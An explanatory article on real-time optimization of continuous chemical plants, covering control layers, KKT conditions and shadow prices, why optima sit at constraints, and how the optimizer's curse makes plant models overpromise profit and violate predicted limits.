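# Process optimizers, model error and operation at plant constraints

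## How does software choose the operating point of a continuous plant?

A continuous plant turns raw material into product without stopping, often for months at a time. Oil refineries and most large chemical plants run this way. The plant's operating point is the combination of temperature, pressure and flow rate at which it runs. In many plants, people still choose it from experience. In others, a computer uses a mathematical model of the process to search for the most profitable operating point every few hours.

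A distillation column, for example, separates a liquid mixture such as methanol and water by boiling it, so that the more volatile part leaves at the top and the rest at the bottom. For a given feed rate and pressure, Skogestad and Kaistha (2019), in *Economic process control*, count two quantities left to choose: the boilup (vapour rising from the bottom) and the reflux (condensed liquid returned to the top). Profit is the value of the two products minus the cost of feed and energy. The column must meet purity specifications on both products, keep flows between their minimum and maximum, and not exceed the vapour rate above which it floods, meaning that liquid can no longer run down against the rising vapour. More boilup can make the products purer but raises the steam bill.

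### The layers of control

In nearly all plants, engineers split this work by speed into layers rather than leaving it all to one program. Each layer sends targets to the one beneath it. Most of these targets are set points, the values at which a lower-level controller holds its variables. Dowling and Zavala give the following time scales in *Redesigning Decision-Making Architectures to Exploit Multi-Scale Electricity Markets*.

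| Layer | Time scale | What it sends down |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | weeks to months | production and inventory targets |
| Scheduling | days to weeks | a schedule that meets those targets |
| Real-time optimization | hours to days | the most profitable set points |
| Model predictive control | minutes to hours | set points for single control loops |
| Regulatory control | seconds to minutes | valve positions |

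Safety interlocks sit below this stack and are separate from it. The British safety regulator HSE describes a safety instrumented system as sensors and logic that detect a dangerous condition, and final elements, such as valves, that bring the plant to a safe state. The benchmark standard for these systems in the process industries is BS EN 61511. Interlocks matter because, as HSE points out, companies normally design their everyday control systems to maximise production, not to prevent accidents. But interlocks guard only against hazards, so none will trip if a bad set point merely yields methanol with too much water in it.

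The regulatory layer consists of many small feedback loops. In each loop, a controller compares a measurement, such as a temperature or a liquid level, with its set point and moves a valve to reduce the difference. The usual algorithm is PID control, which calculates the valve movement from the current difference, its sum over time and its rate of change. PID control needs almost no model of the plant.

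Model predictive control (MPC) coordinates many such loops at once. At every sampling instant, as Zotică, Pérez-Piñeiro and Skogestad (2021), in *Supervisory control design for balancing supply and demand*, explain, the controller takes the current measurements as its starting point and computes the best sequence of moves over a finite horizon. It applies only the first move. At the next instant it solves the whole problem again with fresh measurements. In its ordinary form MPC penalizes distance from the set points that come from above. (Economic MPC puts profit itself in that place.)

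Real-time optimization (RTO) handles the economics. Its model usually describes the plant at steady state, after transients have died out, and can be very large. Naysmith and Douglas, in *Review of Real Time Optimization in the Chemical Process Industries*, mention a system with over 36,000 variables and 31,000 equations. In their description of an RTO cycle, the software first waits until the plant is close enough to steady state. It then reconciles the measurements, adjusting them slightly so that the mass and energy balances close, and deals with grossly wrong readings. Next it refits the model's parameters to the cleaned data, searches the refitted model for the most profitable set points, and sends those down. When the plant has settled again, a new cycle begins. According to Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad (2022), in *Real-Time optimization as a feedback control problem*, most commercial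 packages follow this refit-then-optimize pattern, known as two-step RTO.

Planning and scheduling cover feed purchases, storage and production capacity. They are based on the plant's average behaviour, whereas RTO is based on its present condition. Both layers optimize economics, so Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad warn that their optimal solutions can conflict.

Several layers of controllers can act on one plant because they respond at different speeds. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, gives a rule of thumb that each layer should respond 4 to 10 times more slowly than the one below. A simple first-order loop completes 98.2% of its response to a new set point within four time constants, so the upper layer can treat the lower one as if it responded immediately. At a ratio of 3 or less, the layers start to interact and performance degrades. The separation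 also lets engineers use a different model in each layer, typically a nonlinear steady-state model for RTO and a linear dynamic model, fitted to plant experiments, for MPC.

The full stack is less common than textbooks suggest. Skogestad writes that industrial plants usually have no optimization layer, and operators either handle the economics manually or build them into the control layer. RTO and MPC both date from the 1970s, but Skogestad writes in *Plantwide process control* that the expected growth "never came"; MPC is still used mostly in refineries and petrochemical plants. Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad blame the cost of building models, long waits for steady state, solvers that fail to converge, and a shortage of staff who can maintain the software, so it often gets turned off.

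### One problem, two sets of functions

Write $u$ for the list of inputs the optimizer may choose, such as feed rates and temperatures. Let $\Phi$ stand for profit per hour, and let each limit take the form $g_i(u) \le 0$. For methanol that may contain at most 0.5% water, $g$ is the water content minus 0.5. The problem that the company would like to solve concerns the plant, meaning the real process, which the subscript $p$ marks:

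$$\max_u \; \Phi_p(u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_p(u) \le 0.$$

Nobody has these functions. The optimizer solves the same problem with the model's functions in their place:

$$\max_u \; \Phi(u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(u) \le 0.$$

$u_p^*$ and $u^*$ denote the two solutions. In *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization*, Marchetti, François and colleagues (2016) state both problems (using cost instead of profit, which reverses the sign of the objective) and identify where they differ. Engineers know the prices and the formula that turns flows and compositions into money, but they do not know how the plant's outputs respond to its inputs. All the error therefore enters through the predicted outputs. A limit on an input itself, such as a valve that cannot open beyond 100%, carries no error.

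Plant-model mismatch is any difference between the model's predictions and the plant's behavior. Marchetti and colleagues trace it to three sources, which can occur together. The mismatch is parametric if the equations are right but the numbers in them are wrong, for example a heat-transfer coefficient that dates from before the exchanger fouled. It is structural if the equations are wrong or incomplete, as when a model leaves out a side reaction. Disturbances are the third source, because they change the plant while the model stays the same.

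In *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption*, Rebello, Fontana and colleagues (2026) simulated a unit that purifies methane by adsorbing carbon dioxide at high pressure and releasing it at low pressure, and optimized it with a neural network. When a disturbance raised the carbon dioxide fraction of the feed from 0.40 to 0.50, methane purity at the chosen operating point fell from 92.3% to 76.9%. The network's prediction for that point did not change, because the network had no input for feed composition.

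Even small errors in a model's predictions matter, because profit margins are thin. Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026) use a simulated vinyl acetate plant as a benchmark in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*. The plant's best achievable profit is 7.4% of revenue, which they call typical of commodity chemicals. At that margin, with costs held fixed, a 1% error in predicted revenue causes an error of about 13.5% in predicted profit.

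### Gradients, KKT conditions and shadow prices

The gradient of profit, $\nabla\Phi$, lists how much profit changes per unit change in each input. If the optimum is not at a limit, the gradient there is zero, since otherwise some small move would raise profit. At a constrained optimum, some moves may still raise profit, but to first order each would violate an active constraint, which is a limit the operating point already touches.

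The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions put this in symbols. At the model's optimum $u^*$ there is a number $\mu_i$ for every limit such that

$$\nabla\Phi(u^*) = \sum_i \mu_i \nabla g_i(u^*), \qquad \mu_i \ge 0, \qquad \mu_i\, g_i(u^*) = 0, \qquad g_i(u^*) \le 0.$$

In the first equation, the weighted gradients of the limits balance the gradient of profit. Because $\mu_i g_i = 0$, a limit with room to spare has zero weight and drops out of that balance. The conditions require smooth functions and active limits whose gradients are linearly independent. They are only first-order, so a point can satisfy them without being a maximum, and a full check also examines curvature.

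Mathematicians call $\mu_i$ a Lagrange multiplier, and economists call it a shadow price, the profit gained for each unit the limit moves outward. Suppose a reactor earns $100u - 0.5u^2$ dollars an hour at a feed rate of $u$ tonnes an hour, each tonne releases 0.8 megawatt-hours of heat, and the cooling system can remove at most 60 megawatts. Then $g(u) = 0.8u - 60$. The cooling limit lowers the best feed rate from 100 to 75, where profit is still rising by 25 dollars per extra tonne. The KKT equation is therefore $25 = 0.8\mu$, which gives $\mu = 31.25$, so another megawatt of cooling would be worth about 31 dollars an hour. Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad show that holding a plant a small distance $\varepsilon$ inside an active limit costs $\mu\varepsilon$, so a safety margin of one megawatt would also cost this reactor about 31 dollars an hour.

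The level of profit appears nowhere in the KKT conditions. A model that overstates profit by 1,000 dollars an hour at every operating point still leads to the right one. What the model does have to get right is the position of the active limits and, in general, the slopes of profit and of those limits. (The reactor is a lenient case. With one input and one active limit, the profit slope needs only the correct sign, and the position of the limit settles the rest.)

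### Measured limits and predicted limits

Suppose the model puts the heat release at 0.75 megawatt-hours per tonne when the true value is 0.8. The optimizer picks a feed rate of 80 tonnes per hour, which releases 64 megawatts of heat, but the equipment can remove only 60. The harm depends mostly on whether anything measures the heat load.

If an instrument measures the constrained variable continuously, ordinary feedback can correct the error. A controller holds the measured load at 60 megawatts, the feed rate returns to 75, and the model's error at this limit causes almost no loss. Most temperatures, pressures, flows and levels are measured continuously. In their account of feedback methods, Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad assume that plants measure all their constraints, since operators need to monitor them anyway.

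That premise does not hold everywhere. Naysmith and Douglas note that plants leave some variables unmeasured because of cost, inconvenience or technical infeasibility. Composition is often one of them, and *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats concentration as difficult to measure in real time even in a simple stirred-tank reactor. For a limit on such a variable, the plant relies on a laboratory sample or a prediction. If the limit in the example were on an impurity that rose with the feed rate in the same way as the heat load, and the laboratory took eight hours to report it, the plant would process 640 tonnes of feed at the wrong point before anyone found out. A soft sensor, which estimates composition from temperatures and flows, shortens the wait, but it is also a model and has its own errors. Model error therefore does most of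 its damage at predicted limits. Measured limits are still subject to instrument error, but the model no longer determines how close to them the plant runs.

### Three ways to build the model

Dake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of model. First-principles models consist of conservation laws and thermodynamics with a few adjustable parameters. They extrapolate well beyond the operating data if their structure is right, but they are expensive to build and maintain. Hybrid models keep the known balances and use a neural network for the part that nobody can derive, most often the reaction rates. Pure neural-network models learn everything from data. They require little process knowledge, but their predictions may violate conservation of mass, and their accuracy drops quickly outside the range of the training data.

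Speed is another reason to use networks. Rebello and colleagues cite about 1,500 core-hours for optimizing one adsorption cycle with a detailed model. A surrogate model, which is a fast approximation fitted to the detailed one, cuts this to minutes. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes learned functions that replace the whole RTO or MPC layer rather than only the model.

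Whichever kind a company chooses, the model will be wrong somewhere. The optimizer uses it to compare many candidate operating points and picks the one with the highest predicted profit. That prediction includes the model's error, so the error affects which point is chosen. If the errors were random and unrelated to the choice, they might largely average out over time.

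## Why is the most profitable operating point usually on a limit?

The model's errors matter most where the optimizer's search tends to end, which in most plants is on one or more limits. *A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control* (Soliman, Swartz and Baker, 2008) states that the steady-state optimum of a chemical plant generally lies where several constraints intersect. *Economic impact of disturbances and uncertain parameters in chemical processes* (Figueroa, Bahri and colleagues, 1996) likewise describes optimal operation as operation on several active constraints. The reasons are partly economic and partly geometric.

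### Throughput, purity and energy

A plant normally sells its product for more than the raw material and energy cost. Each extra tonne adds that margin to profit, because wages and capital cost the same however much the plant makes. Profit therefore rises with the feed rate until some piece of equipment reaches its capacity, for example when a column floods or a furnace reaches its maximum heat output. Jagtap, Kaistha and Skogestad (2011) note in *Plantwide Control for Economic Optimum Operation of a Recycle Process* that producing 1% more can bring in millions of dollars of extra revenue.

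Plants have an incentive to purify a product only as much as the specification requires. *Active Constraint Regions for Optimal Operation of Distillation Columns* (Jacobsen and Skogestad) uses prices of 2 dollars per mole for a column's top product and 1 dollar for its bottom product. The top product must be at least 95% pure, and a buyer pays the same for 95% as for 99%. Every mole of the cheap component that leaves with the top product therefore sells for 2 dollars instead of 1, and the column saves the energy needed to remove it. Engineers call the rule of staying just inside the specification "avoid product giveaway". It assumes that the price does not rise with purity and that extra purity takes energy.

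Skogestad (2000), in *Plantwide control*, quantifies the giveaway for a column that separates propylene from propane. The propylene must be at least 99.5% pure, and buyers don't pay more for higher purity. Making it 99.6% pure costs about 0.09 dollars a minute, or 2% of the column's profit.

Spray dryers, which turn liquid foods and chemicals into powder, offer the same incentive, since the powder is sold by weight and any water left in it sells at the powder's price. But according to Petersen (2016), operators tend to set the exhaust-air temperature high to meet the moisture limit reliably and to stop powder sticking to the walls. As a result, the powder is often very dry and the dryer wastes energy. In *Comparison of three control strategies for optimization of spray dryer operation*, Petersen, Poulsen and colleagues simulated a dryer with disturbances recorded in industry. Replacing the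 usual fixed target with MPC and an RTO layer, which adapt the operating point to the disturbances, raised profit by 8.61%.

Both low and high energy prices can make a limit the most profitable operating point. When steam is cheap, a column earns the most at its maximum boilup, because the extra vapour recovers valuable product that would otherwise leave at the bottom. When steam is expensive, the most profitable boilup is the lowest one that keeps the bottom product within its specification.

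### Why a linear problem ends in a corner

Suppose profit and all limits are linear in the inputs, and the plant is strictly inside every limit. The slopes of profit are the same everywhere, so unless they are all zero, moving in some direction keeps raising profit until the plant reaches a limit. The plant can then move along that limit, in a direction that does not lower profit, until it reaches a second. With two inputs, two limits fix the point, which is a corner of the permitted region. With $n$ inputs, it takes $n$ limits. The argument requires the region to be bounded in every direction, which real equipment ensures. If profit is constant along an edge from the best corner, every point on that edge is optimal, including the corner at the other end.

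Suppose a plant makes $x$ tonnes an hour of one product and $y$ of another, with margins of 300 and 200 dollars a tonne. Both products pass through a column that can take 10 tonnes an hour. Only the first needs a furnace, which can heat at most 6 tonnes an hour.

$$\max_{x,\,y}\; 3x + 2y \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + y \le 10, \quad x \le 6, \quad x, y \ge 0.$$

The region has four corners, so comparing four numbers solves the problem. The last column of the table shows the same corners with wrongly estimated margins of 2.4 and 2.5.

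| Corner $(x, y)$ | Limits that meet there | True profit | Profit at the estimated margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | no $x$, no $y$ | 0 | 0 |
| (6, 0) | furnace, no $y$ | 18 | 14.4 |
| (6, 4) | furnace, column | 26 | 24.4 |
| (0, 10) | column, no $x$ | 20 | 25 |

The optimum is (6, 4), with a profit of 26. The KKT equation at this point is $(3, 2) = 2\,(1, 1) + 1\,(1, 0)$, so the shadow price is 2 for the column and 1 for the furnace. One more tonne of column capacity allows one more tonne of $y$, worth 2. One more tonne of furnace capacity allows one more tonne of $x$, worth 3, but that tonne displaces a tonne of $y$ from the column, so the net gain is 1.

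Suppose the furnace limit is 6 but the model uses 6.5. The optimizer picks (6.5, 3.5) and predicts a profit of 26.5. The predicted gain is the shadow price times the error, $1 \times 0.5$, but the plant would have to overload the furnace by 0.5 to get it. If the model instead uses a limit of 5.5, the optimizer picks (5.5, 4.5), which is safe but less profitable, and the plant earns 25.5.

Errors in the margins, by contrast, cost nothing as long as both estimates are positive and the estimate for $x$ stays above the estimate for $y$. With estimates of 2.5 and 2.4, for example, the optimizer still picks (6, 4). With 2.4 and 2.5, it jumps to (0, 10), which shuts down the first product, and predicts a profit of 25 when the actual profit is 20. A shift of 0.1 in each estimate therefore raises the loss from zero to 6, with no smaller loss beforehand as a warning.

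### When the optimum lies inside the limits

Real plants are nonlinear, so profit can peak before the plant reaches a limit. But Skogestad reports from earlier work on distillation that if the process is not too nonlinear, the optimum has as many active constraints as there are inputs to choose.

Jacobsen and Skogestad plot a case that helps explain why the most profitable point is usually on a limit. They hold the top product of their column at 95% purity and the feed at 1.4 moles a second, which leaves only the purity of the bottom product to choose. It must be at least 99.00% to meet its specification, and the maximum boilup keeps it from going above about 99.17%. When energy is cheap, profit rises all the way across this window, so the best point is at the boilup limit. When energy is expensive, profit falls all the way across, so the best point is at the purity limit. On their map, the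 profit curve peaks inside the window only for energy prices between roughly 0.0136 and 0.0144 dollars per mole of vapour. At other prices it peaks outside the window, where the plant cannot operate.

An optimum lies inside the limits only if profit rises and then falls within the permitted range as a variable increases. Skogestad gives the example of a stirred reactor in which A turns into the desired product B, which then decays into C. Little B has formed if the material leaves too soon, and much of it has decayed if the material stays too long, so the concentration of B peaks at an intermediate residence time (the average time material spends in the reactor).

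The vinyl acetate plant of Dake and colleagues has several such trade-offs. High feed rates shorten the residence time and reduce the yield, while low ones reduce production. Recycling more gas improves the yield but takes a lot of energy. The plant has a single best operating point, which lies inside its limits partly because the benchmark's designers set the minimum production requirement to zero.

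### Maps of active constraints

Which limits are active depends on the current disturbances, parameters and prices, as Skogestad notes in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026). Several studies have mapped how the set of active limits changes.

The simplest map of active limits is for Jacobsen and Skogestad's column, and it plots feed rate against energy price. Three limits (two purities and the maximum boilup) could give eight combinations, but only three feasible ones occur. The purity limit on the valuable top product is active in all three. At an energy price of 0.010 dollars, it is the only active limit until the feed rate reaches 1.233 moles a second, when the boilup limit also becomes active. Above a price of 0.0144 dollars, the second active limit is the other purity limit instead, at any feasible feed rate. Beyond 1.435 moles a second, no operating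 point satisfies all three limits.

Which limits are active depends as much on the payment terms as on the equipment. If the buyer pays only for the valuable component in the same column's top product, giveaway itself no longer costs anything, and the map has five regions, including one where no limit is active. The purity limit that was active everywhere is now active only above an energy price of 0.106, about ten times the lowest price on the first map. Two columns in series, with five limits and constant prices, give eight regions out of a possible 32.

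Jagtap and colleagues follow a simulated plant with a reactor, two columns and a recycle stream as its feed rate rises. The purity limit on the product, 99%, is always active. The others join one at a time:

| Fresh feed (kmol/h) | Active limits besides purity | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 95 | reactor volume | $1.94 million at 70 |
| 95 to 165 | the above and first column's boilup | $2.88 million at 100 |
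| above 165 | the above and reactor temperature | $4.24 million at 170, $4.38 million at 182.1 |
| 188.7 (maximum) | the above and second column's boilup | $4.35 million |

Profit peaks at 182.1, slightly below the highest feed rate the plant can manage. Past that point, a side reaction consumes so much raw material that extra feed costs more than it earns. If the product price were much higher, the optimum would move to the last limit as well.

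A map can be less orderly than this. In *Active Constraint Regions for Optimal Operation of Chemical Processes*, Jacobsen and Skogestad (2011) found five regions for a similar but simpler plant. The best recycle flow was zero at both low and high feed rates, but not in between. At low rates the reactor converts nearly everything, so there is nothing worth recycling, and at high rates the column has no capacity left for recycled material.

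An optimizer uses its model to determine which region the plant is in, so a model error can put it on the wrong side of a boundary. Close to the boundary, this may reduce profit very little. In the single-column map, the shadow price of boilup is zero at a feed rate of 1.233 and rises only slowly until the feed rate reaches about 1.37. Over that range the boilup limit is active, but staying a little below it hardly affects profit.

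### What an error costs inside a limit and at one

At a smooth interior optimum the slope of profit is zero, so a small error $\delta$ in the operating point costs about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, k\, \delta^2,$$

where $k$ is the curvature of profit at its peak. At an active limit the loss is the $\mu\varepsilon$ of the cooling example, in proportion to the distance $\varepsilon$ from the limit. Halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter in the first case and to a half in the second. In Skogestad's stirred reactor, a residence time 20% too long lowers the concentration of B from 20% to 19.83%, a relative loss of less than 1%.

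In the propylene column, one product's purity is at its limit and the other's is free, so the two can be compared directly. Skogestad changes the impurity in each product by 20%. Raising the impurity of the free bottom product from its best value of 4% to 4.8% costs 0.012 dollars a minute. Cutting the impurity of the propylene from 0.5% to 0.4% costs about seven times as much. Jagtap and colleagues' plant shows a similar contrast. Overshooting the best feed rate by 3.6% reduces yearly profit by 0.6%. But at a feed rate of 170, a control scheme that must keep the first column's boilup nearly 7% below its maximum, as a margin for disturbances, makes about 6% less profit than one that needs no margin.

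These losses occur on the safe side of a limit. Past the limit, predicted profit may keep rising while the product fails its specification or the equipment overloads, and no formula for lost profit accounts for those failures.

Not every interior optimum is flat, and flatness also depends on which variable the plant holds constant. In the same propylene column, a 20% error in the ratio of reflux to feed costs 0.119 dollars a minute, ten times as much as the 20% error in the bottom impurity. A flat peak also helps little if the model puts it far from the plant's true peak. Dake and colleagues found large losses from models that fitted their plant's data well.

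An optimum at a limit has one advantage over an interior optimum, because feedback can hold a measured limit whatever the model predicts, as in the cooling example. The two-product plant needs two controllers for this. The first cuts $x$ from 6.5 back to 6, which leaves $y$ at 3.5 and the column with spare capacity, so the profit is only 25. The second keeps the column full, which raises $y$ to 4 and restores the full profit of 26. Skogestad shows that simple controllers, with logic that switches between them, can follow limits even as the set of active limits changes.

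In the distillation maps, boilup is an easy limit to operate at because the plant can set it to its maximum. Purity is harder when the plant has to predict it. With constant product prices, the purity of the most valuable product is the only limit active in every region, so a plant that relies on a predicted purity is exposed to model error in that prediction wherever it operates.

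## Why does picking the best predicted point also pick model errors?

An operating point can have the highest predicted profit because it is good or because the model overrates it.

Suppose a plant can run at four operating points, with these profits in dollars an hour:

| Operating point | True profit | Model error | Predicted profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | −400 | 600 |
| B | 980 | +50 | 1,030 |
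| C | 950 | +120 | 1,070 |
| D | 700 | +200 | 900 |

The optimizer picks C, so the company expects 1,070 dollars and gets 950. This disappointment of 120 dollars is the model's error at C. The loss from choosing C is a separate quantity, 50 dollars, because the plant could have made 1,000 dollars at A. The company is disappointed even though the model's predictions for the four points are 7.50 dollars too low on average.

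The optimizer maximizes the sum of true profit and model error, so it tends to select points with favourable errors, which make a point look more profitable, or further from a limit, than it is. In the table, the model is most wrong at A, but the error there is unfavourable, so the optimizer avoids A. D has the most favourable error of the four points, but its true profit is too low for the optimizer to choose it. Among points with similar true profits, the optimizer chooses the one with the most favourable error.

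The choice depends only on the differences in predicted profit between points, so an extra error of 300 dollars at every point would raise the disappointment to 420 dollars but leave the loss at 50 dollars.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this disappointment is systematic. They had in mind executives ranking investments by estimated value, but the argument covers any choice among uncertain estimates. Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of option $i$ (not a shadow price here) and $V_i$ an unbiased estimate of it, so for any fixed option the average of $V_i$ is $\mu_i$.

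Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that takes one line. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $j$ the option with the highest true value. Then

$$V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_{i^*} - \mu_j \;\ge\; V_j - \mu_j.$$

The first inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than $j$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than $i^*$. The right-hand side averages zero because $j$ does not depend on the estimates. The left-hand side is the disappointment, so its average cannot be negative. That average is strictly positive if some other option sometimes has a higher estimate than $j$. Unbiasedness does not apply to $i^*$ because $i^*$ depends on the errors and is not fixed in advance.

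Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three options that are all worth exactly zero. The estimates are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three then averages 0.85. The result scales, so if a model's errors have a standard deviation of 200 dollars an hour, the best-looking of three equally good operating points will look about 170 dollars better than it is. More options make the disappointment larger, though at a diminishing rate:

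| Number of equally good options | Average disappointment, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

With 30 options it is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes.

Gelman (2026), who independently reached much the same result with two colleagues in 2007, stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the naive estimate of what the decision will bring is too high. This does not mean the decision is bad. Gelman also notes that the curse resembles the winner's curse in bidding, where the firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

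### What makes the effect large or small

Disappointment is greatest when the three options are equally good, because even perfect estimates would be the same for all three. Smith and Winkler also spaced the three true values evenly, a distance $\Delta$ apart, and kept the standard deviation of the estimates at one. The disappointment figures in their original paper came from a faulty simulation, so the figures here are from their 2007 correction.

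| Spacing $\Delta$ | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

(The original paper had 0.22 at a spacing of 1, less than half the correct value.) Disappointment is greatest at a spacing of zero, but the loss there is zero because all the options have the same true value. At a spacing of 1, the decision-maker picks a wrong option 27% of the time, and each wrong pick loses at least one standard deviation. Near a flat interior optimum, many operating points have almost the same true profit, so model errors largely determine which one the optimizer picks, but the loss is small.

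Correlation between the errors usually makes the effect smaller. Suppose two options have equal true values, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the optimizer picks an estimate that is too high 75% of the time, because at least one of the two is. If the errors always agree, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time and is right on average. If they always disagree, the chosen estimate is always too high. Smith and Winkler expect positive correlation in practice, since estimates often depend on the same quantity, such as the amount of oil in a field that a company could develop in several ways.

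A plant model uses nearly all the same equations and parameters for each prediction, so two feed rates that differ by 0.1% have nearly the same error. Searching a million closely spaced points is therefore like choosing among far fewer independent estimates. The average disappointment depends on how much the error varies over the range that the optimizer searches. For ten equally good points with normal errors, it is 1.54 standard deviations if the errors are independent, but $1.54\sqrt{1-0.9}$, or about 0.49, if the correlation between any two errors is 0.9.

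The bias also exists when the options form a continuous range. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives it from Jensen's inequality for decisions that minimize average cost over a sample of data. For a plant, the equivalent is that the average of the highest predicted profit is at least as high as the highest average predicted profit.

Without its cooling limit, for example, the reactor that earns $100u - 0.5u^2$ dollars an hour does best at a feed rate of 100 tonnes an hour, where it earns 5,000 dollars. Suppose the model is exact at that feed rate but has the slope of profit wrong by 4 dollars per tonne, with even odds of too high or too low. Its average error is then zero at every feed rate. If the slope is too high, the optimizer picks 104 tonnes, and if it is too low, 96. In both cases the predicted profit is 5,008 dollars and the actual profit is 4,992. Half of the 16-dollar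 shortfall is predicted profit that no feed rate could have delivered, and the other half is profit lost by not running at 100 tonnes. Doubling the slope error would quadruple both.

### One chance in $2^m$ at the limits

Favourable errors matter more at limits, because there they can lead to a violation as well as lost profit. If a predicted limit is active at the model's optimum $u^*$, the model's value $g_i(u^*)$ is zero. The plant's value at the same point is therefore equal to the error:

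$$g_{p,i}(u^*) = \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i = g_{p,i}(u^*) - g_i(u^*).$$

A positive $\varepsilon_i$ is a favourable error, and the plant violates the limit. A negative one leaves unused room. Suppose that both signs are equally likely and that the errors at different limits are independent. Each limit then holds with probability one half, and all $m$ of them hold with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m.$$

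If a model's errors are independent and equally likely to go in either direction, a plant run at its predicted limits has a 50% chance of staying within one limit, 25% for two and 12.5% for three. With three limits, the plant would therefore violate at least one seven times out of eight.

Only limits that depend on a prediction count towards $m$. A column that runs at its maximum boilup and at a predicted purity limit has two active limits, but $m$ is 1. The formula also doesn't account for how far the plant goes past a limit. With normal errors, the chance that the plant exceeds none of three limits by more than one standard deviation of that limit's error is about 60%.

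Correlation between the model's errors can raise or lower the chance that the plant meets all its limits. If one wrong parameter shifts all three limits in the same direction, they hold or fail together, and the chance is back to 50%. If the model instead predicts the total amount of an impurity correctly but divides it wrongly between two products that are both at their purity limits, one product must contain more impurity than predicted, so the plant always violates one of the two limits.

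The chance of staying within an active limit falls below even when the optimizer can choose which limit to run against. Suppose there are two equally profitable ways to raise production, each stopped by its own predicted limit, with independent errors of similar size. The optimizer chooses the way whose limit appears further off. The plant then stays within that limit only if both errors make the limits look closer than they are, which happens 25% of the time, even though only one limit is active.

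### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with what the decision-maker would have expected beforehand. If the true values follow a normal distribution with mean $\bar\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\mu$, and the estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma_V$, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\mu_i = \bar\mu + \alpha\,(V_i - \bar\mu), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma_V^2/\sigma_\mu^2}.$$

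Suppose engineers know from experience that set-point changes alter profit by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 100 dollars an hour, and that the model's prediction errors have a standard deviation of 200 dollars an hour. Then $\alpha = 1/(1+4) = 0.2$, so when the model predicts a gain of 300 dollars an hour, the expected gain is only 60.

This correction removes the curse if the prior and the error model are right. The raw estimates are unbiased given the true values, but only the estimates are available when the optimizer picks a point. The corrected values are unbiased given those estimates, so picking the highest of them introduces no bias.

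If $\alpha$ is the same for every option, shrinkage corrects the forecasts without changing the ranking. The ranking can change when some predictions are more reliable than others. Suppose a second operating point has a predicted gain of 240 dollars and lies close to where the plant has run for years, so the prediction error there has a standard deviation of only 50 dollars. Its $\alpha$ is 0.8 and its corrected gain is 192 dollars, compared with 60 dollars for the first point. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomized experiments, also distinguishes picking the best option from estimating its value accurately, and shows that the optimal correction depends on which of these is the goal.

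Ben-Haim points out that the probability distributions are hard to obtain. An organization that has run many similar experiments can estimate them from past results. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) takes a similar approach, using a prior common to all experiments and a shrinkage factor that varies between them. A plant typically has one model and a history concentrated around a few operating points. To shrink the model's predictions properly, engineers would need to know the size of the error at every point the optimizer might visit, including points where the plant has never run, and the correlations between these errors.

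The formula also assumes that the errors average zero. A model that leaves out a side reaction may overrate high temperatures in every cycle, and no choice of $\sigma_V$ describes an error that always has the same sign. Shrinkage also doesn't make a predicted limit safe. The corrected estimate is still about as likely to be too high as too low, so a plant that runs exactly at the corrected limit has about an even chance of violating the true one. With $m$ independent limits, the chance of respecting them all is again about one in $2^m$.

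Ben-Haim's alternative needs no prior. The decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable result and picks the option that can absorb the largest error before falling below it. With a minimum gain of 100 dollars, the first operating point can absorb an error of $(300-100)/200 = 1$ standard deviation and the second $(240-100)/50 = 2.8$, so this method also picks the second. It still needs a scale for the error at each point, and finding that scale for a plant is much of the original difficulty.

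### Do plants get the profit that the optimizer predicts?

A model's predicted profit is easy to check in a simulation. Dake and colleagues distinguish the profit that a model predicts from the profit that their simulated plant makes at the recommended point, and they measure the loss against the plant's known optimum. A real plant's optimum is unknown, and its profit also changes with feed, weather and prices, which may be why few audits have been published.

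The most informative one is from Brazil. Câmara, Quelhas and Pinto (2016), in *Performance Evaluation of Real Industrial RTO Systems*, examined two commercial two-step systems on crude oil distillation units and analysed 1,000 runs of one of them over three months. The step that refits the model converged in only 59.7% of the runs. For the optimization results they calculated two measures:

- The predicted gain compares profit at the new set points with profit at the current operating point. It was positive every time, as it should be for a converged run. The median was 0.01%.
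- The check compares profit at the start of a run with the profit that the previous run predicted. Its median was negative, so in more than half of the cases the profit fell short of the prediction.

The optimizer's curse would produce a negative median, but this result doesn't prove that the curse was the cause. The fitted parameters had changed between runs, and the feed may have changed too. The RTO system's own model also calculated both figures, and Câmara and colleagues caution that these match real profit only if the model is perfect.

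Their other results do suggest that noise drove many of the changes. Parameters describing the crude oil often moved by 20% between successive runs, typically an hour or two apart, although the oil changed about once a week. With fluctuations that large and a median predicted gain of 0.01%, most of the recommended moves were probably not real improvements.

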